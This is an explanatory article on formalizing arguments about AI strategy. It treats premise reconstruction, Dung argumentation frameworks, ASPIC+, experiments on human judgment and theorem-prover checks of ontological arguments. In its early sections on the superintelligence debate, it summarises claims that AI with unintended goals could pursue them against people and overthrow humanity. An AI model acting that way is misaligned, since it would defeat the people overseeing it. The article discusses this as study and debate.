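# Formalizing arguments about AI risk strategy

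## What does it mean to formalize an argument about AI strategy?

Formalizing an argument means stating its premises, its conclusion and the steps between them explicitly enough that a person or a computer can check the argument using fixed rules. Logicians and philosophers have long done this in their own fields. Some researchers now do it with arguments about AI, including those about AI strategy, which concerns what companies and governments should do about systems that may eventually outperform people at nearly all mental work.

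### The disputes over strategy

Some people want careful developers to build the most capable systems. Dario Amodei (2026) describes this as the founding idea of Anthropic, the company he runs, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a responsible company near the front of the field can push its rivals toward better practice, because recruits, customers and journalists reward it, and so lower the risk from everyone's systems. Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the field, and he wants legislation to slow the most dangerous stretch of development. He still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable.

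In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that labs should keep building smarter AI but agree on limits to how far its abilities may exceed people's. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring AI's abilities by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But as Ana Maria Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

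Others want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning an AI better than every human at almost every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, predict that a superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Jakub Kraus (2025) describes their proposed treaty, under which states would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to ban it before another warning shot.

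People have also long disagreed about whether to publish model weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Supporters say that publishing them lets outsiders study the systems and makes power less likely to gather in a few companies. Opponents answer that nobody can recall weights once they are public, or stop a malicious user from removing the safeguards.

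People in these disputes often talk past one another, partly because they leave some of their premises unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI that guests had voiced on the Lex Fridman Podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument relied on at least one unstated claim. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out 42.5% of their value judgments and 39.7% of their definitions. Koçak and colleagues suggest that the speakers thought these were obvious. The models had to judge what each argument needed, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

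Inconsistent vocabulary is another difficulty. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably. Philosophers often use "existential risk" broadly, to mean the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to keep the term for extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate mean by it.

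Two people with similar views can be for and against "a unilateral pause" without contradicting each other, because they may mean different things by it. In the fall of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized activists who want an AI company to stop by itself and raise the alarm. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, the company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Alexander supports a global pause, and Zvi (2026), in a rebuttal titled *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, allows that the practical differences are smaller than they first look.

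### A short example

The sentence "AI systems will become very capable, so they will endanger us" contains one premise, a claim offered in support of another. The premise is that AI systems will become very capable. The conclusion, the claim the premise is meant to support, is that they will endanger us.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the usual test: an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. AI systems could design drugs and run factories better than any person and still harm nobody. The premise that AI will outperform us would then be true and the conclusion that it will endanger us false, so the argument is invalid. This holds even if AI will in fact endanger us, because validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

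The speaker presumably had something more in mind. A claim that an argument needs but that its author does not state is a hidden premise, and Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness*, a logic textbook, tells students to supply such premises themselves. The result is a reconstruction, an analyst's explicit version of an argument that its author gave in ordinary prose:

- AI systems will become very capable.
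- If AI systems become very capable, they will endanger us.
- Therefore, AI systems will endanger us.

C stands for "AI systems will become very capable" and E for "AI systems will endanger us". The argument then has the form "C; if C then E; therefore E", which is valid whatever C and E stand for.

Few of the people above would dispute C. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human abilities in domain after domain, and those who want a halt want one because they expect the same. The two sides disagree about the if-then claim. Yudkowsky and Soares accept it for superintelligence because they think developers grow these systems through training and can neither read nor reliably steer the goals that result. Amodei thinks the size of the danger depends on what developers and governments choose to do about safeguards, testing and holding a model back when something looks wrong. Writing the argument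 out in three lines makes it clear that debating how capable AI will become would not bring the two sides closer.

An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. People want arguments to be sound, not just valid. Replacing the if-then claim with "If AI systems become very capable, they will not endanger us" gives an argument that is still valid but has the opposite conclusion. Choosing between the two arguments requires evidence about AI.

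Claims are inconsistent when they cannot all be true. Someone who accepts both premises and also believes that AI systems will not endanger us has inconsistent beliefs. They have to give up one of the three, but logic alone doesn't determine which, because any two of them can both be true.

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their view on the main question. Premises are not always cruxes. Suppose a woman accepts the if-then claim because she expects AI systems to pursue goals of their own, and a colleague persuades her that developers can prevent this. She may still accept the claim because she fears misuse just as much, for instance by a small group that designs a pathogen with AI's help. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish misuse and accidents from the route to extinction in which AI systems pursue their own goals. Amodei, by contrast, has stated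 a crux in print. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even a critic who doubts this promise knows which belief to challenge.

### What formalizing can show

Besides revealing missing premises, as in the example, formalizing can show that a word is used in two senses. "Capable" might mean "good at difficult tasks" in the first line of the reconstruction and "able to overpower people who resist" in the second. Both lines sound plausible, but connecting them requires a further premise, that systems good at difficult tasks will be able to overpower people. Kraus raises this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares when he writes that intelligence is not the same as power. Phrases about likelihood cause the same problem. *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien's guide to productive disagreement, retells a story about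 Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s, whose analysts all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

Formalizing can also show that a set of claims cannot all be true, or that claims which look contradictory are consistent. OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and Altman and Brockman also say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. These statements are consistent as long as there is some way to build smarter AI and keep control of it. A hostile reader can produce a contradiction by adding the claim that beyond some point any smarter AI takes control away from people, and by reading "keep building" as "keep building without end", which OpenAI's limits rule out.

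Formalizing an argument cannot show that its premises are true. Kraus argues that the case for AI doom depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen in the world before the first superhuman system arrives. Even a flawless proof that took Yudkowsky and Soares's answers as premises would not settle these questions.

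### Four tools

An argument map is a diagram of claims joined by lines that show which claims support or oppose others. In a map of the short example, the two premises would jointly support the conclusion, and Amodei's objection would oppose the if-then claim. People draw these maps and judge them by eye, without computing an answer.

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments with a record of which attacks which. It leaves out what the arguments are about. Fixed rules determine from the attacks alone which sets of arguments, called extensions, a reasoner can accept together.

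A theorem prover is software that searches for, or checks, a proof that a conclusion follows from stated premises. Someone must first translate the premises and conclusion into a formal language. Theorem provers are usually used with a model finder, which searches for a situation in which given claims are all true. Finding one shows that the claims are consistent. Given C and the denial of E, a model finder would find the harmless, very capable AI that showed the original argument to be invalid.

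A probability model replaces "true" and "false" with degrees of belief. For the short example it is one line:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)

P(E | C) is the probability that AI endangers us given that it becomes very capable. Suppose two people both think AI has a 90% chance of becoming very capable and would pose no danger otherwise. If one sets P(E | C) at 10% and the other at 90%, their overall probabilities that AI endangers us are 9% and 81%, and the difference comes entirely from P(E | C).

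### The hope and the doubt

People who favor such methods hope that opponents can find the exact point on which they differ. Sabien's guide describes a conversational version, which the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit, taught in its workshops. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a double crux, a second claim B that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. On Sabien's account, they have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they can now look for evidence.

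A reader of Sabien's earlier essay, also called *Double Crux*, objected that if B implies A, and not-B implies not-A, then the two claims are equivalent, and asked how one could then explain the other. The answer is probably that they are equivalent only given everything else the two debaters believe, and that B may be far easier to check. Sabien concedes that nobody has formally studied whether the technique works. Koçak and colleagues have a more modest aim. They think that knowing which premises a debate rests on can help observers and policymakers see where new evidence would matter, even if the debaters never change their minds.

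Doubters accept the logic but think it is the easy part, because anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if all that is true, then so is my conclusion". The remaining work is to find out whether the added premise is true, which in AI strategy means predicting how machines that do not yet exist will behave. Some disputes may not reach that stage because, as another reader of the earlier essay pointed out, people with different rules for deciding what to believe can agree on where they differ and still disagree about what would settle it.

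The translation from prose is also open to doubt. "AI systems will become very capable" could mean all of them, most of them or at least one, and "endanger us" could mean extinction or only a slightly higher chance of accidents. Each reading produces a different argument, and a computer checks only the one it is given. Swoboda and colleagues, who rewrote popular arguments against AI existential risk as numbered premises, say that exegetical accuracy was not their main concern and that they attribute the premises to no one in particular. That is a fair way to test a line of thought, but any critic they cite can deny having made the argument.

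## How does an argumentation framework decide which arguments stand?

An argumentation framework records only attacks between arguments, so it avoids much of the trouble of translating prose into logic. The computer scientist Dung introduced the idea in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung wanted to turn an old saying about quarrels, "The one who has the last word laughs best", into rules that a computer could follow.

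In Dung's first example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first speaker blames the other government for not recognizing his own. The second replies that the first speaker's government doesn't recognize hers either. These arguments attack each other, so neither speaker is ahead. The first speaker then calls the other government a terrorist government, which would justify his government's refusal to recognize it. Nobody answers this, so he has the last word and wins, whether or not the accusation is true.

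### Sets of arguments that hold together

The attacks in a framework are a list of pairs (X, Y), each meaning that argument X attacks argument Y. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by at least one member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and Dung proposes that a rational person accepts only admissible sets.

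There are usually several of these, so Dung defined narrower kinds of extension:

- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
- The grounded extension is the most cautious choice. To compute it, start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument that these defend, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.

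If F(S) is the set of all arguments that a set S defends, the grounded extension is the smallest S for which F(S) = S.

Suppose someone argues that companies should publish model weights because outsiders can then study the systems (A). A critic answers that outsiders lack the computing power to study such large systems (B). A third person points out that universities can rent computing power (C). B attacks A, and C attacks B. The table gives the result for this chain and for two arguments that attack each other, with ∅ for the empty set.

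| | C attacks B, B attacks A | A and B attack each other |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free sets | ∅, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, C} | ∅, {A}, {B} |
| Admissible sets | ∅, {C}, {A, C} | ∅, {A}, {B} |
| Preferred extensions | {A, C} | {A} and {B} |
| Stable extensions | {A, C} | {A} and {B} |
| Grounded extension | {A, C} | ∅ |

In the chain, {A} is not admissible because B attacks A and nothing in the set attacks B. {B} is not admissible because C attacks B and nothing in the set attacks C. The grounded extension starts with C because nothing attacks it. C defends A, so A enters at the next step, and then the process stops. A stands under all three kinds of extension.

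In Dung's example of a mutual attack, one argument is that Richard Nixon was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he presumably was not because he was a Republican. Each argument defends itself by attacking the other, which gives two preferred extensions, both stable. The grounded extension is empty because there is no unattacked argument to start from, so a cautious reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

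The rules can also give different results for a single argument. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, give an example with four arguments. The first is that Cody does not fly, so Cody cannot escape by flying. The second, that Cody is a bird and therefore flies, attacks the first. The third and fourth, that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat, both attack the second. They also attack each other, because Cody cannot be both. There are two preferred extensions, one with the rabbit argument and one with the cat argument, and both include the first argument. The grounded extension is empty, because every argument has an attacker. Logicians call this pattern floating reinstatement. An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every extension, and credulously accepted if it belongs to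 at least one.

Some frameworks have no stable extension. For example, if a framework's only argument attacks itself, the only conflict-free set is the empty set, which attacks nothing and so is not stable. Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be empty.

### Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that setting out an argument in premises shows opponents exactly what they have to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, does this for the claim that machines more intelligent than people will design still more intelligent machines, and so on until they have left us far behind. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human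 is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

- Equivalence: before long, absent defeaters, AI will exist.
- Extension: if AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
- Amplification: if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
- Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

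The amplification premise has drawn the most objections. Chalmers supports it by induction. If δ is the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its maker, and every system in the series can build one more intelligent than itself by at least δ, then enough steps lead to superintelligence. The argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

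Chalmers admits that the thesis may fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might produce only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations there are. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) raises the related objection that Chalmers and other defenders of the hypothesis rely on implausible assumptions about growth.

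### Four verdicts on one premise

*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, a public exercise in encoding debates so that software can evaluate them, applies Dung's approach to the amplification premise. It adds arguments in rounds and reports the extensions after each.

| Round | New in this round | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four counterarguments, on an equal footing with the case for the premise | Two, one with the premise and one with the counterarguments |
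| 2 | A reply from Chalmers to each counterargument | One, with the premise |
| 3 | An attack on the proportionality thesis | One, without the premise |
| 4 | An attack by the proportionality thesis in return | Two, one with the premise and one without |

The counterarguments are that an AI+ might not want to build a successor, that returns might diminish, that people might prevent it, and that resources might run out. In the first round, each counterargument and the case for the premise attack each other, as in the Nixon example. Chalmers replies that an AI+ would probably value creating a greater one, that the proportionality thesis counters diminishing returns, that people are unlikely to keep up preventive measures forever, and that there will probably be enough resources. Nothing attacks these replies at this point, so they stand, the counterarguments are rejected, and the premise is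 in the only extension.

The third round adds the "complexity brake", the idea that progress gets harder as the systems to be understood get more complex. It attacks the proportionality thesis, so that premise no longer stands. In the fourth round, Chalmers might answer that the complexity brake is just another argument from diminishing returns, which the thesis already counters. The thesis and the complexity brake now attack each other, and neither clearly wins.

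The verdict changed between the rounds because the list of attacks changed, not because anyone learned anything new about AI. Small choices in drawing up that list matter a great deal. In the second round, the proportionality thesis attacks the argument from diminishing returns, but not the reverse. Since the two contradict each other, it would be at least as natural to list the attack in both directions. The second round would then also have two extensions, and Chalmers would not have won it.

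The third verdict depends on a similar choice. If the complexity brake attacked only Chalmers's reply, the argument from diminishing returns and the case for the premise would be left attacking each other, and there would again be two extensions. The premise loses outright only if the brake also attacks the case for it directly. That attack is reasonable because the proportionality thesis is part of the case, but somebody has to notice this and add the attack to the framework.

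Two of the original counterarguments may not belong on the list at all. The premise already contains the words "absent defeaters", and Chalmers counts both disinclination and active prevention as defeaters. So the possibility that an AI+ would not want a successor, or that governments would ban one, is no objection to the premise as he wrote it. It is an objection to the further prediction that superintelligence will actually arrive, which is the one that matters for policy. (Chalmers says that a lack of resources could fall on either side of this line.)

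The exercise is still useful because, by the last round, it has narrowed the dispute over the premise to one conflict, between the proportionality thesis and the complexity brake. Its author concludes that the next step is to examine the arguments behind each. The list of attacks is far from complete. According to the exercise's workbook on Chalmers's paper, which is also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers later analyzed 26 responses to it.

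In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil would like software to track which arguments stand during live debates. It could show students who is winning and which statements they have to answer to change that. Modgil also hopes that people and AI systems could reason together about ethical questions this way, so that human values inform the AI's conclusions.

### Putting the content back

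A Dung-style framework doesn't specify why one argument attacks another. Modgil and Prakken point out that the theory is too abstract to guide anyone in constructing arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, or in ensuring that the results are rational. They work on ASPIC+, a system that grew out of a European Union research project and fills this gap. Users write down premises and rules, which determine the arguments and attacks.

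An argument in ASPIC+ is either a single premise or a chain of smaller arguments that a rule connects to a conclusion. Strict rules hold without exception, as in "if it is a square, it has four sides". Defeasible rules hold only normally, as in "if it is a bird, it flies". In their course *Argumentation theory*, Vesic and Doder (2024) distinguish three ways to attack an argument:

- Undermining attacks a premise, provided that the premise is an assumption and not an axiom.
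- Rebutting attacks a conclusion that someone reached by a defeasible rule.
- Undercutting attacks the inference, by giving an exception to the rule.

Vesic and Doder's exercise for students shows how the last two work. An animal is a bird and a penguin. One rule is that birds fly, and another is that penguins do not. The first rule gives an argument that the animal flies and the second an argument that it doesn't, and these arguments rebut each other. With only these rules, there are two preferred extensions, and the grounded extension leaves open whether the animal flies. Adding a third rule, that the first does not apply to penguins, produces an argument that undercuts the argument for flying. Nothing attacks this new argument, so the argument for flying is rejected, and every kind of extension now includes the conclusion that the animal does not fly.

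All three kinds of attack are possible against Chalmers. The complexity brake undermines his case, because it attacks the proportionality thesis, which is one of his premises. An independent argument that superintelligence will never exist would rebut his conclusion. A lack of interest in building successors works best as an undercut: an AI+ may well be able to design something more intelligent, but the step from "it can" to "it will" holds only under normal conditions. (The exercise also encodes an objection by Müller and Cannon to the case for existential risk as an undercut.)

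ASPIC+ removes one of the problems in the exercise, because the analyst no longer has to remember to draw the second arrow. Once the proportionality thesis is written as a premise of both the case for amplification and the reply about diminishing returns, an attack on the thesis automatically counts against both. But the analyst still chooses the premises and rules, and decides which rules allow exceptions.

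Analysts can also add preferences between arguments. Modgil explains that an attack then fails if its target is strictly preferred to the attacker. A preference might reflect how reliable a source is, how certain the premises are, which of two laws is newer, or which values matter more. In the fourth round of the exercise, the premise loses again, but only for people who think the complexity brake is stronger than the proportionality thesis, because they can ignore the thesis's attack on the brake.

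Other extensions record support as well as attack, or give each argument a weight. Dung's own theory has no separate support relation, although C in the weights example helps A by attacking A's attacker. Weights can represent preferences or probabilities. If they represent preferences, an argument that nothing attacks is accepted whatever its weight. But if the weight is a probability of 0.3, a reasoner should disbelieve the argument even though nobody has objected to it.

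### Do people judge arguments this way?

Rahwan and colleagues approached 20 people in public places in Dubai and asked them to rate conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). In one example, Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill. The counterargument is that Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone usage. The defence is that Mary is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. Across six such sets, people rated the original conclusion 5.9 on average when they saw it alone, 4.0 after the counterargument and 5.2 after the defence.

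So the defence only partly worked. In Dung's theory, a fully defended argument is as acceptable as one that nobody attacked. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection, even a bad one, makes people think of others. They found the same partial recovery with 47 more participants, and no sign that it was weaker when the two defending arguments contradicted each other, as in the story of Cody. That result favours preferred extensions over grounded ones.

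It is less clear whether the participants saw the attacks that the experimenters intended. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed the materials to 27 students and 14 researchers who specialize in argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the specialists identified the intended one-way attacks as one-way. Most thought that the arguments attacked each other. This is understandable, because the claims that Mary limits her phone usage and that she does not limit it count equally against each other. A and B in the weights example also count equally against each other, but A would stand even if it attacked B in return, because C would still defeat B.

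Cramer and Guillaume then wrote clearer arguments and tested them on 130 students in Luxembourg, who discussed them in small groups before giving their final answers. In the pattern of the Cody example, grounded extensions leave both the original argument and its attacker undecided, while preferred extensions accept the original and reject the attacker. The students' judgments of these two arguments matched the preferred extensions 100% of the time when the topic was scientific publications, 97.5% when it was a calculation tool, and 67.5% when it was news reports. Content also affected how students judged the simple chain of three arguments. Only 40% accepted the defended argument when it came from a news report, perhaps because it claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion.

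To keep such knowledge out, the same researchers invented an island where some inhabitants lie about buried treasure. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019) describes the experiment. Sixty-one students judged 60 arguments in 12 frameworks, and every attack was one islander's claim that another could not be trusted. Grounded extensions predicted 75.0% of the answers and preferred extensions predicted 68.4%, compared with a third for guessing. A newer rule called CF2 did about as well as the grounded one, predicting 75.5%. Within a group of arguments that attack one another in a circle, CF2 accepts any conflict-free set that is as large as possible, even if the set cannot defend itself.

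The averages combined two groups of students. Of the 49 who answered coherently, 22 followed the grounded rule closely, while CF2 best predicted the answers of the other 27. The grounded rule left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so students could easily follow it by choosing "undecided" whenever they saw some reason for doubt. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that the rule did better than in their earlier study because the new task was harder and more students used this easy strategy.

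In an earlier experiment from 2014, reported in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren also found that people's judgments matched the theory in most cases. But whether a rule matches ordinary judgment doesn't settle whether it is correct. When combined with a structured system such as ASPIC+, CF2 can accept some claims but not another that follows from them by strict rules. That is a flaw for an analyst who wants to expose contradictions in a debate about AI, however well CF2 predicts students' judgments.

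In all these studies the researchers themselves specified the attacks. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, instead asked people to identify the attacks in two short dialogues about flu vaccines. They collected 80 sets of answers from 69 people recruited online, who had all passed tests of language, attention and comprehension. After each exchange, participants marked whether a statement was a reason for or against an earlier one, or related to it in some way they couldn't name.

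In the dialogue about hospital staff, no more than half of the 40 participants identified all the intended attacks at any step. Only 30% did at the last step, and only seven people did at every step. The first speaker claimed that hospital staff do not need flu shots, and the second objected that staff are often exposed to the virus and would benefit from the shots. Eighteen participants took the objection as a reason against the claim, and another 18 took it as a reason for the claim. Polberg and Hunter think the participants were still confused about the task at that point, and most did see the attack at later steps. Even so, the dialogue consisted of six short statements on a familiar subject, and was far simpler than anything in the dispute over superintelligence.

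Participants also marked many statements as supporting one another, and Dung's notion of defence could not account for all of these links. Other participants could see that two statements were connected but not how. Polberg and Hunter recommend recording support explicitly and giving a probability to each possible version of the framework, instead of assuming that everyone has the same one in mind. For example, someone who gave the round-two attacks in the Chalmers exercise a 60% chance of being the right list, and the round-three attacks a 40% chance, would give the amplification premise a 60% chance of standing.

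## What have theorem provers found in philosophical arguments?

Argumentation frameworks treat each argument as a single unit, while theorem provers check the steps inside it. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly tried theorem provers on arguments for the existence of God. These arguments are short, and critics have looked for flaws in them for centuries, so researchers can tell whether a prover has found anything new.

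### The working method

Once the premises are in a formal language, the analyst uses a model finder to check whether they are consistent. Anything follows from inconsistent premises, so a proof from them would be worthless. Next, a prover searches for a proof of the conclusion. If it finds none, the model finder searches for a countermodel, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If the prover finds a proof, the analyst removes premises one at a time to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

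Most of the researchers below used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a person writes a proof and the software checks each step. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) say in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that other proof assistants, such as Lean, would also have worked. They chose Isabelle partly for two tools, Sledgehammer and Nitpick. Sledgehammer sends a question to several outside provers and, if one reports a proof, tries to rebuild it with methods that Isabelle trusts. Nitpick is a model finder that searches small, finite situations. Sometimes neither tool finds anything, and the question stays open.

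The main advantage of theorem provers is speed. A philosopher who changes one premise may need several minutes or much longer to check by hand whether the argument still works. A prover can often check this in seconds, although some searches never finish. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller argue in *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics* that being able to try hundreds of variations changes how people can study an argument.

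### Possibility and necessity

Many philosophical arguments are about what is possible or necessary, and so are many claims about AI strategy, such as Amodei's belief that it is possible to build AI safely. Logicians call these modal claims. Isabelle has no built-in symbols for possibility and necessity, so researchers define them using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be.

A statement p becomes a function that gives "true" or "false" for each world. A relation R records which worlds count as possible from which others. The definitions are then:

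- "Necessarily p" is true at world w if p is true at every world v for which R(w, v) holds.
- "Possibly p" is true at world w if p is true at some world v for which R(w, v) holds.

Suppose there are two worlds, each possible from both, and people control the most capable AI in one but not in the other. In both worlds, it is then possible but not necessary that people control it. The definitions use only "every", "some" and "if", which Isabelle's own logic handles. That logic is "higher-order", meaning that it can be used to state claims about all properties as well as all things. Gödel's argument below requires this.

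Conditions on R correspond to principles about necessity. If every world is possible from itself, then whatever is necessary is true (axiom T). If R always runs in both directions, then whatever is true is necessarily possible (axiom B). The strong logic S5 has both conditions and a third, that any world reachable in two steps along R is also reachable in one. An analyst can add or drop conditions to see which ones an argument needs.

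This kind of encoding describes what is true in a structure of worlds. For a complicated theory, some of those truths may not follow from the theory's own axioms, but a theorem prover could still prove them. To prevent this, Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, first use the structure to verify the theory's axioms and rules, then allow proofs to use only those.

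### Anselm's argument: from three premises to one and back

In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. The philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reconstructed his argument in 1991 with three premises:

1. There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
2. If the conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable does not exist in reality, then something greater than it is conceivable.
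3. Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.

Premises 1 and 3 ensure that exactly one thing fits Anselm's description, so that it makes sense to speak of "the" thing. Suppose that this thing does not exist in reality. By premise 2, something greater is conceivable, which contradicts the description. So it exists in reality. ("There is" in premise 1 doesn't imply real existence, or the argument would be over at the first line.)

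Oppenheimer and Zalta gave all this to Prover9, an automated prover for a simpler logic than Isabelle's. They reported in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) that it had found a proof using only premise 2. The proof led them to a shorter argument of their own. Suppose again that the thing does not exist in reality. By premise 2, something is then greater than it. But "h is greater than the such-and-such" can only be true if there is a such-and-such. So something fits the description, which means that nothing greater than it is conceivable. This contradicts premise 2, as before.

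Garbacz (2012) objected that Prover9's simplification of the ontological argument came from the way Oppenheimer and Zalta had encoded it. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017), in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, conceded much of this. They had used one formula for two different claims, "the F is G" and "there is such a thing as the F". They had also introduced a name for God, and in Prover9 every name must refer to something. With a more faithful encoding, Prover9 needs all three premises. They still regard their own one-premise argument, which differs from the proof Prover9 found, as valid and interesting.

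The one-premise argument also has a hidden premise. Blumson entered the argument into Isabelle for *Anselm's God in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), and Nitpick found a countermodel. The argument needs the assumption that nothing can be greater than a thing that isn't there to be compared. Prover9's encoding had built this in for every predicate, so nobody had to state it. Once Blumson added it for "greater than", Sledgehammer found a two-step proof.

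Blumson also showed that, given this assumption, premise 2 is equivalent to God's existence. If God exists, then "if God does not exist, something greater is conceivable" is automatically true, because its if-part is false. Because of this equivalence, an atheist has no reason to grant the premise, which Oppenheimer and Zalta had already called questionable in 2011. Blumson checked one attempt to support it independently, but that attempt assumes that whatever people can conceive of is there to be described. The largest positive integer may be a counterexample, since people seem able to think about it although it doesn't exist.

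Oppenheimer and Zalta then revised premise 2 to cover every conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable, instead of referring to "the" thing (Vestrucci 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence*). This answers some of Garbacz's criticisms, but the argument again needs premises 1 and 3. Oppenheimer and Zalta continue to defend a refined version in *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II* (2022).

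So the main result did not hold up, but the exercise did show how much the argument depended on premise 2. Philosophers have long argued over whether "exists" is a genuine predicate, like "is red", but no version of the argument that Blumson tested needs to assume that it is. Premise 3 has attracted less attention, but it looks false because two people can be equally great.

### Gödel's axioms

The logician Kurt Gödel wrote a two-page argument for God's existence, dated 1970. Its one undefined term is "positive", which applies to properties. A God-like being has every positive property. An essence of a thing is a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has, and a thing has necessary existence if every essence of it necessarily has an instance. The main axioms are:

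- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.
- Any combination of positive properties is positive.

The first two axioms imply that every positive property can have an instance. A positive property that could not have one would imply every property, including its own negation, because nothing could have it and lack another. The property and its negation would then both be positive, which the axioms rule out. Being God-like is a combination of positive properties, so a God-like being is possible. The axioms about necessity then imply that a God-like being necessarily exists.

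In the 2010s the theorem prover Leo-II derived a contradiction from Gödel's axioms, which surprised Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo, who were using it. The steps are short:

1. An impossible property, such as being different from itself, implies every property.
2. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of every thing.
3. A thing has necessary existence only if all its essences have instances. An impossible property has none, so nothing can have necessary existence.
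4. But necessary existence is positive, and positive properties can have instances.

Gödel's definition doesn't require a thing to have its own essence. Dana Scott, whom Gödel had shown an early sketch, added this requirement because it seemed natural, and so avoided the contradiction without knowing about it. With the requirement added, Nitpick finds a model with one world and one God-like being, and the provers verify the whole argument.

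The novelty of the discovery is debatable. When Timothy Chow called the flaw a "minor, fixable bug" on a mailing list, Benzmüller (2022) replied in the thread *Odifreddi* that as far as he knew nobody had reported it before Leo-II. Benzmüller and Scott later found that Robert Adams, in an introduction to Gödel's text, had pointed out that an impossible property would be an essence of everything and that undesirable conclusions follow, but he had not said that the axioms were inconsistent. Some of Gödel's earlier notes contain the missing clause. The prover proved what had been a suspicion, but the flaw did not affect Scott's version, which had circulated since the 1970s.

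The provers also showed that the argument does not need S5, which critics often object to, because axiom B is enough. Without B or any other condition on the accessibility relation R, Nitpick finds a countermodel to the conclusion with two worlds. Benzmüller and Scott found a second way to repair Gödel's text, by changing the meaning of "necessarily implies" so that an impossible property no longer implies everything. External provers report proofs of one step in this version, but Isabelle has not yet rebuilt them.

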